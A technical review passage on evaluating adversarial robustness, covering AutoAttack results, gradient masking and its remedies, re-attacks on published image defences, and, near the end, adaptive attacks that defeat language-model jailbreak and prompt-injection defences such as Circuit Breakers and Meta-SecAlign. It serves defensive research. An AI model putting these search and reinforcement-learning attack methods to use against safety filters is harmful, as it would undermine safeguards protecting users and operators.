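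The RobustBench website also invites adaptive attacks and is meant to show the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in early 2021, an additional attack lowered the accuracy measured with AutoAttack by only 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. AutoAttack was evidently close to the best that known attacks could do against those models, although its results had corrected many published claims about other models, as a later section describes.

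Croce and colleagues found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on altered or newly collected versions of the dataset. This doesn't rule out the blind spots that Zhang and colleagues found, since a model can keep its rank while its accuracy falls. Robustness also varies between classes. Under L∞ attacks, the models did much worse on deer than their accuracy on unaltered deer would suggest.

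Progress on the leaderboard has been slow and has come with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models under the L∞ budget, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. Their average accuracy on unaltered images was 87.49%, 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap exists because robust models often use older network designs. They were 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

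### How much more training can achieve

Larger networks and more data improve robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with a previous best of 71.07%. It classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used an image-generating model to make more, and trained on 500 million samples. Training took more than 10²¹ FLOPs.

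To decide how large the network and the dataset should be, they first trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas to the losses. For generated images as good as real ones, one of these formulas becomes

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the loss (which combines performance with and without an attack), N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters stand for constants estimated from the experiments. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however large both become. From the fitted value of E, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

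The fit also gives a rough estimate of how many extra pictures CIFAR-10 would need, which Schmidt and colleagues' theorem left open. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI processors. That is up to a billion times the computing used for their best network. In their formula, the most efficient number of images grows roughly with the square root of computing, so the 500 million images would have to grow to more than ten trillion.

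These predictions extend far beyond the experiments. They also assume the same training method and family of networks, and a more efficient method could change the computing needed and the plateau. The same work gives some evidence that efficiency can improve, since a network less than a third the size of an earlier record holder achieved 71.59%, about one point more, with the same amount of computing. Because AutoAttack takes a lot of computing to run, the formulas were fitted to results under 40 iterations of PGD, which tend to be about one point higher than those under AutoAttack.

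The highest reported figures have risen only slightly since then. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal values, which removes part of a perturbation's effect. Bunzel lists a MeanSparse network as the most robust on the leaderboard, at 75.28%. It has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. But suppressing small variations can also flatten the gradients that attacks rely on, so part of the gain could be gradient masking.

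*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a still higher accuracy under attack, 76.4%, for Bartoldson and colleagues' network with a new final stage. Wang acknowledges that this stage obscures gradients, and therefore tested it with a specially designed set of attacks. These may be slightly weaker than AutoAttack, because the original network kept 74.1% accuracy against them and 73.71% against AutoAttack. The 76.4% is therefore not directly comparable with the leaderboard figures. Even if all these figures are right, attacks lower each model's accuracy by 15 to 20 points.

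### Images whose label no longer fits

Some of the remaining failures may occur because the attack changes what the image shows, so the original label no longer fits. The perturbation budget is meant to be too small for this, but CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and high. Attacks on a very robust network sometimes make the original object unrecognisable or produce a visible object of another class.

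Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. They also gave them to GPT-4, a language model that can process images. On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly and did considerably better on the unaltered versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, and for 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

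If people can correctly label all the images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. That is close to the predicted plateau, which may mean that invalid images cause the plateau. But the figure is based on only three people, all members of the research team. It also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attacks were designed to fool the network and not people.

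Invalid images account for only a minority of the failures. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so it still fails on about a fifth of the images whose labels fit. Because of the invalid images, a model could reach 100% at this budget only by giving some images labels that people would consider wrong.

### When more iterations stop helping

The number of iterations an attack needs to break a model can depend more on the attack than on the model, so it is an imperfect measure of how hard the model is to break.

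Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven step sizes. The loss usually levelled off after a few iterations. Very small steps delayed this but did not lead to better results. APGD reached a higher loss with both 25 and 1,000 iterations, so PGD had stopped improving even though stronger perturbations existed.

The number of iterations APGD takes to break an image also depends on its settings. When the user allows more iterations, APGD explores for longer, and the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. It could therefore break an image after 20 iterations in a short run but take 200 to break the same image on the same network in a long run.

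The choice of loss can matter more than the step size or the number of steps. Across 43 models, the strongest standard setting of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with DLR loss. Replacing PGD with APGD, still with DLR loss, reduced it further to 48.53%. All runs used the same number of iterations.

The amount of computation per iteration also varies. For classifiers with a random component, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step, so each iteration took about 20 times as much computation.

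Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to check whether an attack has run for long enough. If the success rate rises, the attack had not converged and the first result overstated the model's robustness. They also recommend plotting success against the number of iterations and trying several step sizes.

This check matters because real attackers are rarely limited to a small number of iterations. Someone who has the model's weights and can run 100 iterations can almost always run 1,000. A model that withstands only the shorter attack delays the attacker by a few seconds or minutes of computing time.

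An attack can miss most of the perturbations that would fool a network even when doubling its iterations barely changes the result. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy loss had zero gradient for almost every input value. Without a gradient to follow, an attack doesn't change its perturbation, so more iterations make little difference. APGD with cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%, while APGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 41.16%.

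Increasing the perturbation budget can reveal that an attack is stuck in this way. With a large enough budget, the attacker can replace the whole image, so a working attack should eventually succeed every time. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the budget until the success rate reaches 100%. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide images on which a supposedly weaker attack succeeds and a stronger one fails.

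There is good evidence that gradient-based attacks have nearly converged for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Their 100,000 restarts of PGD reached similar losses, and later attacks lowered the network's robust accuracy only slightly. AutoAttack reduced it by three points from the reported 47.04%. Another adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 52.81% when its developers attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 iterations per image. AutoAttack measured 52.84% with far less computation, using at most 1,900 iterations and 5,000 queries.

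Convergence on one network doesn't guarantee it on another with the same kind of training. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that starts from an image the model assigns to another class. It then follows the decision boundary towards the original image, because gradients are more likely to be useful near the boundary. This attack lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points more than PGD did on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, but by 11 points more on their MNIST network, even though Brendel and colleagues had tuned both attacks carefully.

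### What a query count measures

Brendel and colleagues also plotted the success of each attack against the number of queries it made. In L2 distance, their attack was considerably more efficient than Carlini and Wagner's older one and ended with smaller perturbations on most of the models. On the MNIST network, the median perturbation size was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the older attack. Anyone who measured effort only with the older attack would have overestimated how hard these networks were to break.

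Even the more efficient attack's curve omits the queries an attacker would need to find good settings if they didn't already know them. For every point on a curve, Brendel and colleagues used the best settings they had found for that number of queries. They tried up to 96 combinations of settings for a single attack, with five repetitions of each.

Two attacks can also succeed on different images with the same number of queries or iterations. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared attacks that may change only a small number of pixels, with a limit of 10,000 iterations or queries per image. Across 13 CIFAR-10 tests, a new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an existing one failed, and the reverse happened in 263 cases.

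Query counts matter more in practice for black-box attacks, because the model's owner can charge for queries or block users who send too many. After 5,000 queries per image, Square Attack left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 53.10% accuracy, while the combined attacks left it with 44.04%. About 9% of the test images therefore had a successful perturbation that Square Attack did not find. For the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's comparison, the share was about 7%. Withholding the weights gives these networks some extra protection, at least against this attack with this many queries.

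Attackers can avoid many of those queries if they have a similar model of their own. In a transfer attack, they use gradients to attack their own model and send only the finished images to the target. Croce and colleagues found that perturbations made for one adversarially trained network often fooled another. A transfer attack can therefore need very few queries to the target, even if it required a lot of computing beforehand.

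If changing an attack's step size, loss or starting point substantially changes the number of iterations or queries it needs, that number describes the particular attack rather than the model. To compare how much effort two models take to attack, researchers have to give the attacker the same access to both, use several strong attacks on each, and check that each attack has either succeeded or stopped improving. If one model still takes many more queries under every attack, the difference probably comes from the model.

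Some measures are meant to describe the successful perturbations themselves instead of the search for them. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses adversarial sparsity, the average distance from points within the budget to the nearest successful perturbation, which is larger when successful perturbations are rarer. Changing the training loss increased this distance at all four budgets tested, which ranged from 4/255 to 16/255. The distance is a property of the network, but researchers still need an attack to estimate it, and a weak attack will make successful perturbations look rarer than they are.

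## How gradient masking makes a model look robust

A gradient-based attack fails when no successful perturbation exists within the budget. It also fails when one exists but the model's gradients don't lead to it, which is called gradient masking. In both cases, the model's answers don't change under attack, so its measured robust accuracy is high.

### A model that rounds its input

Suppose a model takes one number between 0 and 1, rounds it to the nearest 0.1 (with 0.55 going up to 0.6) and answers "yes" if the result is 0.6 or more. Given the input 0.56, it answers "yes". An attacker who may change the input by up to 0.03 wants the model to answer "no".

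Any input below 0.55 would be an adversarial example. But the rounded value is constant except where it jumps, so a tiny change from 0.56 has no effect and the gradient there is zero. If PGD starts at 0.56, it never moves, however many iterations it runs.

A more careful attacker keeps the rounding when computing the model's answer but leaves it out when computing the gradient. Without rounding, a lower input gives a lower score, so the attacker uses this substitute gradient to lower the input in steps of 0.01. The first step reaches 0.55, where the answer is still "yes", and the next reaches 0.54, where it is "no".

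An attacker without gradients can try random changes of up to 0.03 in either direction. These give inputs between 0.53 and 0.59, and a third of that range lies below 0.55. Each guess therefore has a one-in-three chance of success, and the attacker needs about three guesses on average.

One attack never breaks this model, another breaks it in two steps, and a third breaks it in about three guesses. The rounding does not move the decision boundary. A model that skips the rounding and outputs "yes" for scores of 0.55 or more would match this one on every input, and if its score were smooth, ordinary PGD would break it in the same two steps.

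A zero gradient doesn't mean that a model is fragile, either. At 0.60 the gradient is also zero, but the boundary is 0.05 away, so a change of 0.03 can't reach it. The rounding step that Schmidt and colleagues added to MNIST networks gave real robustness for a similar reason.

### Three kinds of masking and their remedies

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three kinds of gradient spoiled by defences and develops an attack technique for each. As the next section describes, seven of the nine published defences it examines produce such gradients.

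Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation has no useful slope or because the computer's arithmetic breaks down. Rounding is one cause, and a published defence called thermometer encoding works in much the same way. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slightly brighter or darker pixel usually gives the same row, so the gradient is zero.

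Attackers can get around a masked gradient by substituting an approximate one. A computer obtains gradients by running the network forwards to get its output, then working backwards to find how the output depends on each input. Athalye and colleagues' method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), keeps the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth one that gives similar results. If the defence is a filter whose output closely resembles its input, the attacker can treat the filter as making no change during the backward pass. Replacing the operation in both directions worked far worse or not at all, probably because the attacker is then attacking a different model.

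Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack its developers had designed for it, with perturbations of up to about 8/255. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% with perturbations half that size and to 0% at the full size. When the developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% robust accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the weak attack used in training, which did not make the network robust to stronger perturbations.

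Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the image or the network on every run, so each run gives a different gradient. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradients of many runs at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 0.5 on average but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the correct sign 69% of the time. The average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.2 and gives the correct sign more than 99% of the time, but takes 25 times as much computation.

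Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off random parts of a network, had been tested only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged just ten gradients at each of many steps, which was enough to reduce its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

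Gradients can vanish or explode in very long computations because they are calculated by working backwards and multiplying the slopes of successive operations. Twenty operations with a slope of 0.1 give a gradient of 10⁻²⁰, and twenty with a slope of 3 give about 3.5 billion. Neither is much use to an attacker. Some defences create such long computations by running an optimisation that "cleans" each image before it reaches the classifier.

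Here the attacker can reformulate the computation. If a function h produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged, the attacker can search over the inputs to h and leave the cleaning step out of the gradient calculation. In symbols, with g for the cleaning step and f for the classifier,

g(h(z)) = h(z), so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

and the attacker needs gradients only for f and h. This works only if the cleaning step does what it should. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each MNIST digit with the closest match that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found successful perturbations among the generator's own images, which a perfect search would have returned unchanged. The real search was imperfect and altered them, so they fell back on BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

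Long chains of computation still cause errors in robustness tests. Some newer defences clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works in many small steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes how evaluations of these defences computed incorrect gradients through those steps.

Most of these remedies require the attacker to do more computing. Athalye and colleagues argue that this does not count as robustness, so a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Working out why the first attack failed takes more effort than the extra computing, but once someone publishes the remedy, later attackers don't have to repeat that work.

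### Defensive distillation

Masking can produce very impressive test results, as defensive distillation did. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. It relies on the softmax, the standard conversion of a network's scores z into probabilities, with an added constant T called the temperature:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

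A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Relabel the training images with its probabilities, so that a badly written 7 might count as 60% a 7 and 40% a 1.
3. Train another network of the same size on these labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when this new network classifies images.

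The developers tested defensive distillation with an attack that uses gradients to choose a few pixels, at most 112 per image, and changes them a lot. On MNIST, distillation at temperature 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 points on either dataset. The gradients also shrank. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for an ordinary network. The developers took this as evidence that the network had become less sensitive to changes in its input. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also withstood FGSM.

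The gradients were small for a different reason. During training, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times as large. When the temperature goes back to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks these scores, and the gradients round to zero. The DLR loss was designed to avoid this problem. Changing the temperature at this stage does not change the network's answers.

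In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) published *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They restored the division of the scores by 100 before computing the attack's gradients and made two other small changes. The attack then succeeded against the distilled network on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network. They acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair because they had adjusted the attack to distilled networks.

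In their longer paper the following month, Carlini and Wagner broke distilled networks on every test image with three new attacks. They also trained networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the average size of perturbation their new L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Perturbations made on an ordinary network, without using the distilled network's gradients, also fooled the distilled network.

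Distillation may have had some real effect, since the average L2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why dividing the scores did not make FGSM work.

Very large scores can mask gradients even in a model with no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, a network gave the two answers scores of about 49 and −49. This gave the less likely answer a probability of about 10⁻⁴³, so the gradient again rounded to zero.

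APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss left this type of network with 64% accuracy even when it could set every pixel to any value. A working attack would have reduced accuracy to at most 50%, because half of the test images were marked bubbles and half were blank, and the attacker could turn them all into the same grey rectangle. When Mahmood and colleagues switched to a two-class version of the DLR loss, which uses the network's scores directly, accuracy fell to 0% even at a budget of 4/255.

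### How one-step training produces masking

Adversarial training with a weak attack can unintentionally mask gradients. This happened, for example, with Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, which misclassified every image perturbed with PGD.

Label leaking can make a model look robust. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation in a single predictable step, so the perturbation carries information about the label. A network can learn to classify images from that pattern instead of recognising the object. The usual symptom is higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images with a budget of 16/255. The network correctly classified 71% of unaltered images and 88.5% of FGSM images at the same budget, but 0% of PGD images at half that budget.

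The other is catastrophic overfitting, in which one-step training produces a network that withstands the training attack and almost nothing else. It doesn't happen in every run. Gomes reports the following accuracies for networks trained and tested at 8/255, two of which came from the same FGSM training method:

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ordinary run | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
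| FGSM, overfitted run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |

If FGSM were the only test, the overfitted network would look by far the most robust of these networks. It is also the most accurate on unaltered images. The figures come from a rough preprint and apparently only a few hundred test images, but a drop from 73% to zero is too large to be sampling error.

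When FGSM is used to approximate the inner maximum of the min-max objective, training lowers the loss only at the point FGSM reaches. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by changing the shape of the loss surface so that FGSM reaches a point where the loss is low. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction and found that in masked networks it rises sharply close to the image and then falls again. FGSM's single step passes over this peak, while PGD takes several steps and can correct its direction along the way.

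Label leaking can't explain all of this. Gomes also trained a network with a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network gives the lowest probability, so the attack never uses the correct label. After training at 16/255, the network had 57% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but only 1.5% under AutoAttack.

Training with PGD avoided the problem in these experiments, but may not always do so. According to *Auto-ART*, Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can lead to gradient masking under certain training settings, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

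### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masked gradients. Each is something that should not happen if the gradient-based attack is working properly:

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has, and the gradients as well |
| One step succeeds more often than many | An attack with many steps should do at least as well, so it has probably become stuck at a local maximum |
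| Unlimited perturbations do not always succeed | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | Random changes to an image mostly cancel out, so a working gradient should find a perturbation more easily |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every perturbation allowed before is still allowed |

The rounding model produces all of these except the second, since PGD fails there with any number of steps. The developers' own tests of thermometer encoding revealed gradient masking. Their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but perturbations made on a different adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%. On one of Mahmood and colleagues' ballot classifiers, the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 64/255 but left it at 45% with an unlimited budget.

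One-step training can produce the opposite of the second sign, with multi-step attacks succeeding far more often than one-step attacks. Gomes therefore adds a large drop in accuracy between a one-step attack and stronger ones to the list of signs. A moderate drop is normal. For example, the PGD-trained network above lost 7.5 points between FGSM and AutoAttack.

Some masked models show only some of the listed signs. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) studied MNIST networks trained with a method that protects the privacy of the training data by limiting each example's influence and adding noise. Earlier researchers had suggested that private training could also make networks more robust. Under some settings, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100%.

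Boenisch and colleagues then attacked three such private networks with the boundary attack, which uses only a model's answers. With an L2 budget of 1, it succeeded on 81% to 95% of images, compared with 19% for an ordinary network of the same design. Most of the private networks' gradients were zero, and the rest were extremely large. But Carlini and Wagner's attack, with no limit on the perturbation, succeeded every time, so the private networks would have passed the check with unlimited perturbations. The attack needed larger perturbations on the private networks than on the ordinary one, which made the private networks look more robust.

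Other checks examine the gradient directly. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. For one of them, the attack did about as well with random noise in place of the gradient, so the gradient was giving it little useful information. *DRIFT* (2025) compared the slope that the gradient predicts for its own defence with the slope measured between two nearby points:

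( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η

Here v is a random direction and η is a small distance. The two slopes nearly agreed, and the gradients were neither tiny nor huge, which *DRIFT* takes as evidence against masking. This evidence is useful but covers only the area right around each image. The rounding model at 0.56 would pass the slope check, because both slopes are zero, but it would fail the check on gradient size. A model might pass both checks if its loss rises smoothly and then falls again a little further out, as in Gomes's one-step-trained networks.

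### A defence that passed the checklist

Carlini and colleagues warn that their longer checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Many researchers nevertheless took the absence of Athalye and colleagues' five signs as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample.

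The defence, parametric noise injection, adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns the amount of noise during adversarial training. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. At a budget of 4/255, PGD left the network without noise at 50.9% accuracy and a network with noise at 60.6%, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step of the attack, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

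The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks tested, which included two network designs and two budgets. The noise appeared to help against ordinary PGD but did harm once the attack averaged its gradients. It may also have weakened the attack used in training, leaving the network less prepared for a strong one. This would fit the noisy network's higher accuracy on unaltered images (82.0%, compared with 78.1% without noise).

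PGD with 10 iterations and 5 restarts used 50 gradients per image, while the averaged attack used 1,250. An evaluator who used only 50 would have credited the noise with protection that disappears with more computation.

Popovic and colleagues relied on the developers' report that the defence passed the checklist and did not repeat the five checks on their own networks. The result is still plausible, because the checks mostly detect attacks that fail badly, and ordinary PGD still fooled the noisy network on many images, though fewer than it should have. Comparing PGD with a black-box attack would not have helped much either, since Carlini and colleagues note that attacks without gradients do poorly against randomised models. They suggest first fixing the randomness and checking that the attack then succeeds. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the checklist,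 but they expect that some masked models would still pass.

### Measuring masking by degree

The checklist gives yes-or-no answers, but the noise defence masked its gradients only partly. Gomes tried to measure how much a network masks its gradients. One of the two most successful measures is the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations for the same image, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. If the gradient at the image is a good guide to where the loss is high, the two perturbations should have similar directions. The other measure compares the perturbations after successive PGD iterations to see how often the attack has to change direction.

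At 8/255, the similarity between FGSM and PGD was 0.72 for the PGD-trained network and 0.07 for the overfitted one. Two published defences scored 0.45 and 0.48, and the others scored between 0.65 and 0.77. When Gomes replaced FGSM with AutoAttack, the accuracy of the two low-scoring defences fell unusually far, from 76% to 39% and from 71.5% to 39%. They had some real robustness, but much less than a one-step test suggested.

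These measures take far less computing than AutoAttack and don't require a new attack for every defence. But a low score doesn't always mean masking. Ordinary networks with no defence scored as low as 0.06, even though PGD fooled them on every image. The scores also vary with network design, so Gomes recommends comparing a network with one of the same design known to be robust.

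## What happened when published defences were attacked again

Gradient checks can raise doubts about a defence, but only a successful attack can prove a reported score wrong. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have tested published defences with their own attacks and lowered almost every score they examined. The scores of image classifiers adversarially trained against a strong attack fell least, although they were modest to begin with.

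### Three rounds against image defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. They did not pick papers that looked easy to break, so the results give a fair picture of that year's conference. Seven of the nine defences masked their gradients. Six of those seven failed completely and one failed partially under the threat models their developers had chosen.

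One of the six defences resizes and pads each image at random. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over the random changes, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. Another defence, PixelDefend, cleans each image with an image generator before classification. Its accuracy fell from a reported 46% to 9%, and adding it to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

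The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. The other method, cascade adversarial training, kept 15% against perturbations about half as large, close to the 16% its developers had reported. This claim held up largely because it was modest. Mądry and colleagues' method keeps more than 70% accuracy against perturbations of that smaller size.

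Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 points. AutoAttack used about as much computing as the original tests had used on average, so better attacks probably explain more of the difference than longer ones.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from ICLR and two similar conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13 using existing techniques. They reported results for every defence they had initially selected. A common mistake among developers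 was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

One of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its slope at one point does not predict its value a little further away. The developers combined this defence with adversarial training and measured 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 against attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

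That attack takes about two million gradient calculations per image, far more than the original test used. But adversarial training without the extra layer does much better against strong attacks, as Mądry and colleagues' network shows. The layer had also weakened the attack used in training, as thermometer encoding had. Tramèr and colleagues found that weak training attacks were a problem in three of the 13 defences.

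Another of the 13 defences took almost no effort to break. The defended classifier's answers varied so much between runs that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake.

### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that tests of language-model defences had become worse than tests of image defences were a decade earlier. Developers typically used a fixed list of known attack prompts, or a general-purpose search for attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences of four kinds: additional instructions in the prompt, training on attacks, separate filter models, and checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

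The selection left out defences that plan all of an agent's actions before it reads any outside material. An injected instruction cannot change such a plan, so most of the attacks in the test set could not have succeeded. These defences suit only a limited range of tasks, but they are an exception to the general picture.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores the model's responses, keeps the promising texts and revises them. One version uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. Another uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work on each defence, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

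Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that only change the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95%. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, limited the search attack's success rate to 71% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

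The results depended on both the model and the defence. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks with no added defence and on 47% with one of the prompt-based defences. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to raise these rates.

### The three defences trained on attacks

Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train models to resist prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 100% of the harmful requests they tried. In every case tested against StruQ, the attack made the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task.

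Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. The search raised this to 96%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the training gives essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker, but their own query counts show that it did slow the search down:

| Model | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
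|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B with PIGuard | 0% | 64% | 93 |

Meta-SecAlign is Llama-3.3 70B with additional training, so comparing the first two rows shows the effect of that training. It cut the fixed attack's success rate to a seventh, but the search needed only about 2.6 times as many queries. The 5% differs from the developers' 2% because Nasr and colleagues ran their own test, on a subset of the tasks. The medians leave out tasks on which the search failed, so the last row understates the effort needed when the filter is added.

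Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on a fixed set of attacks. Developers collect or compute these attacks beforehand, so the model learns to handle them but doesn't train on new attacks that work against it after it changes. Training with the min-max objective addresses this by generating new attacks as the model changes. They say only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

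The evidence for that conclusion comes mainly from images. For example, the cascade method relied partly on attacks computed in advance against another network, and it produced a far less robust network than Mądry and colleagues' method did. But the attacks it computed during training were all one-step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using precomputed attacks.

Generating attacks during training is not enough if those attacks are weak, as the FGSM-trained networks and k-winners-take-all showed. The result for Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, suggests the same for text. This prompt-injection detector was trained with a min-max objective, yet the reinforcement-learning attack evaded it in every case.

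The most encouraging result for text still comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a model against attacks found by search. This made the model much harder for a search to break than training the same model with Meta-SecAlign's fixed template did. Nasr and colleagues' review came too early to include this method, and the evidence for it comes from its developers.

### A contest with 500 people

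Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges had an agent, an ordinary task for it to do and a goal for the attacker. The participants beat every challenge without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

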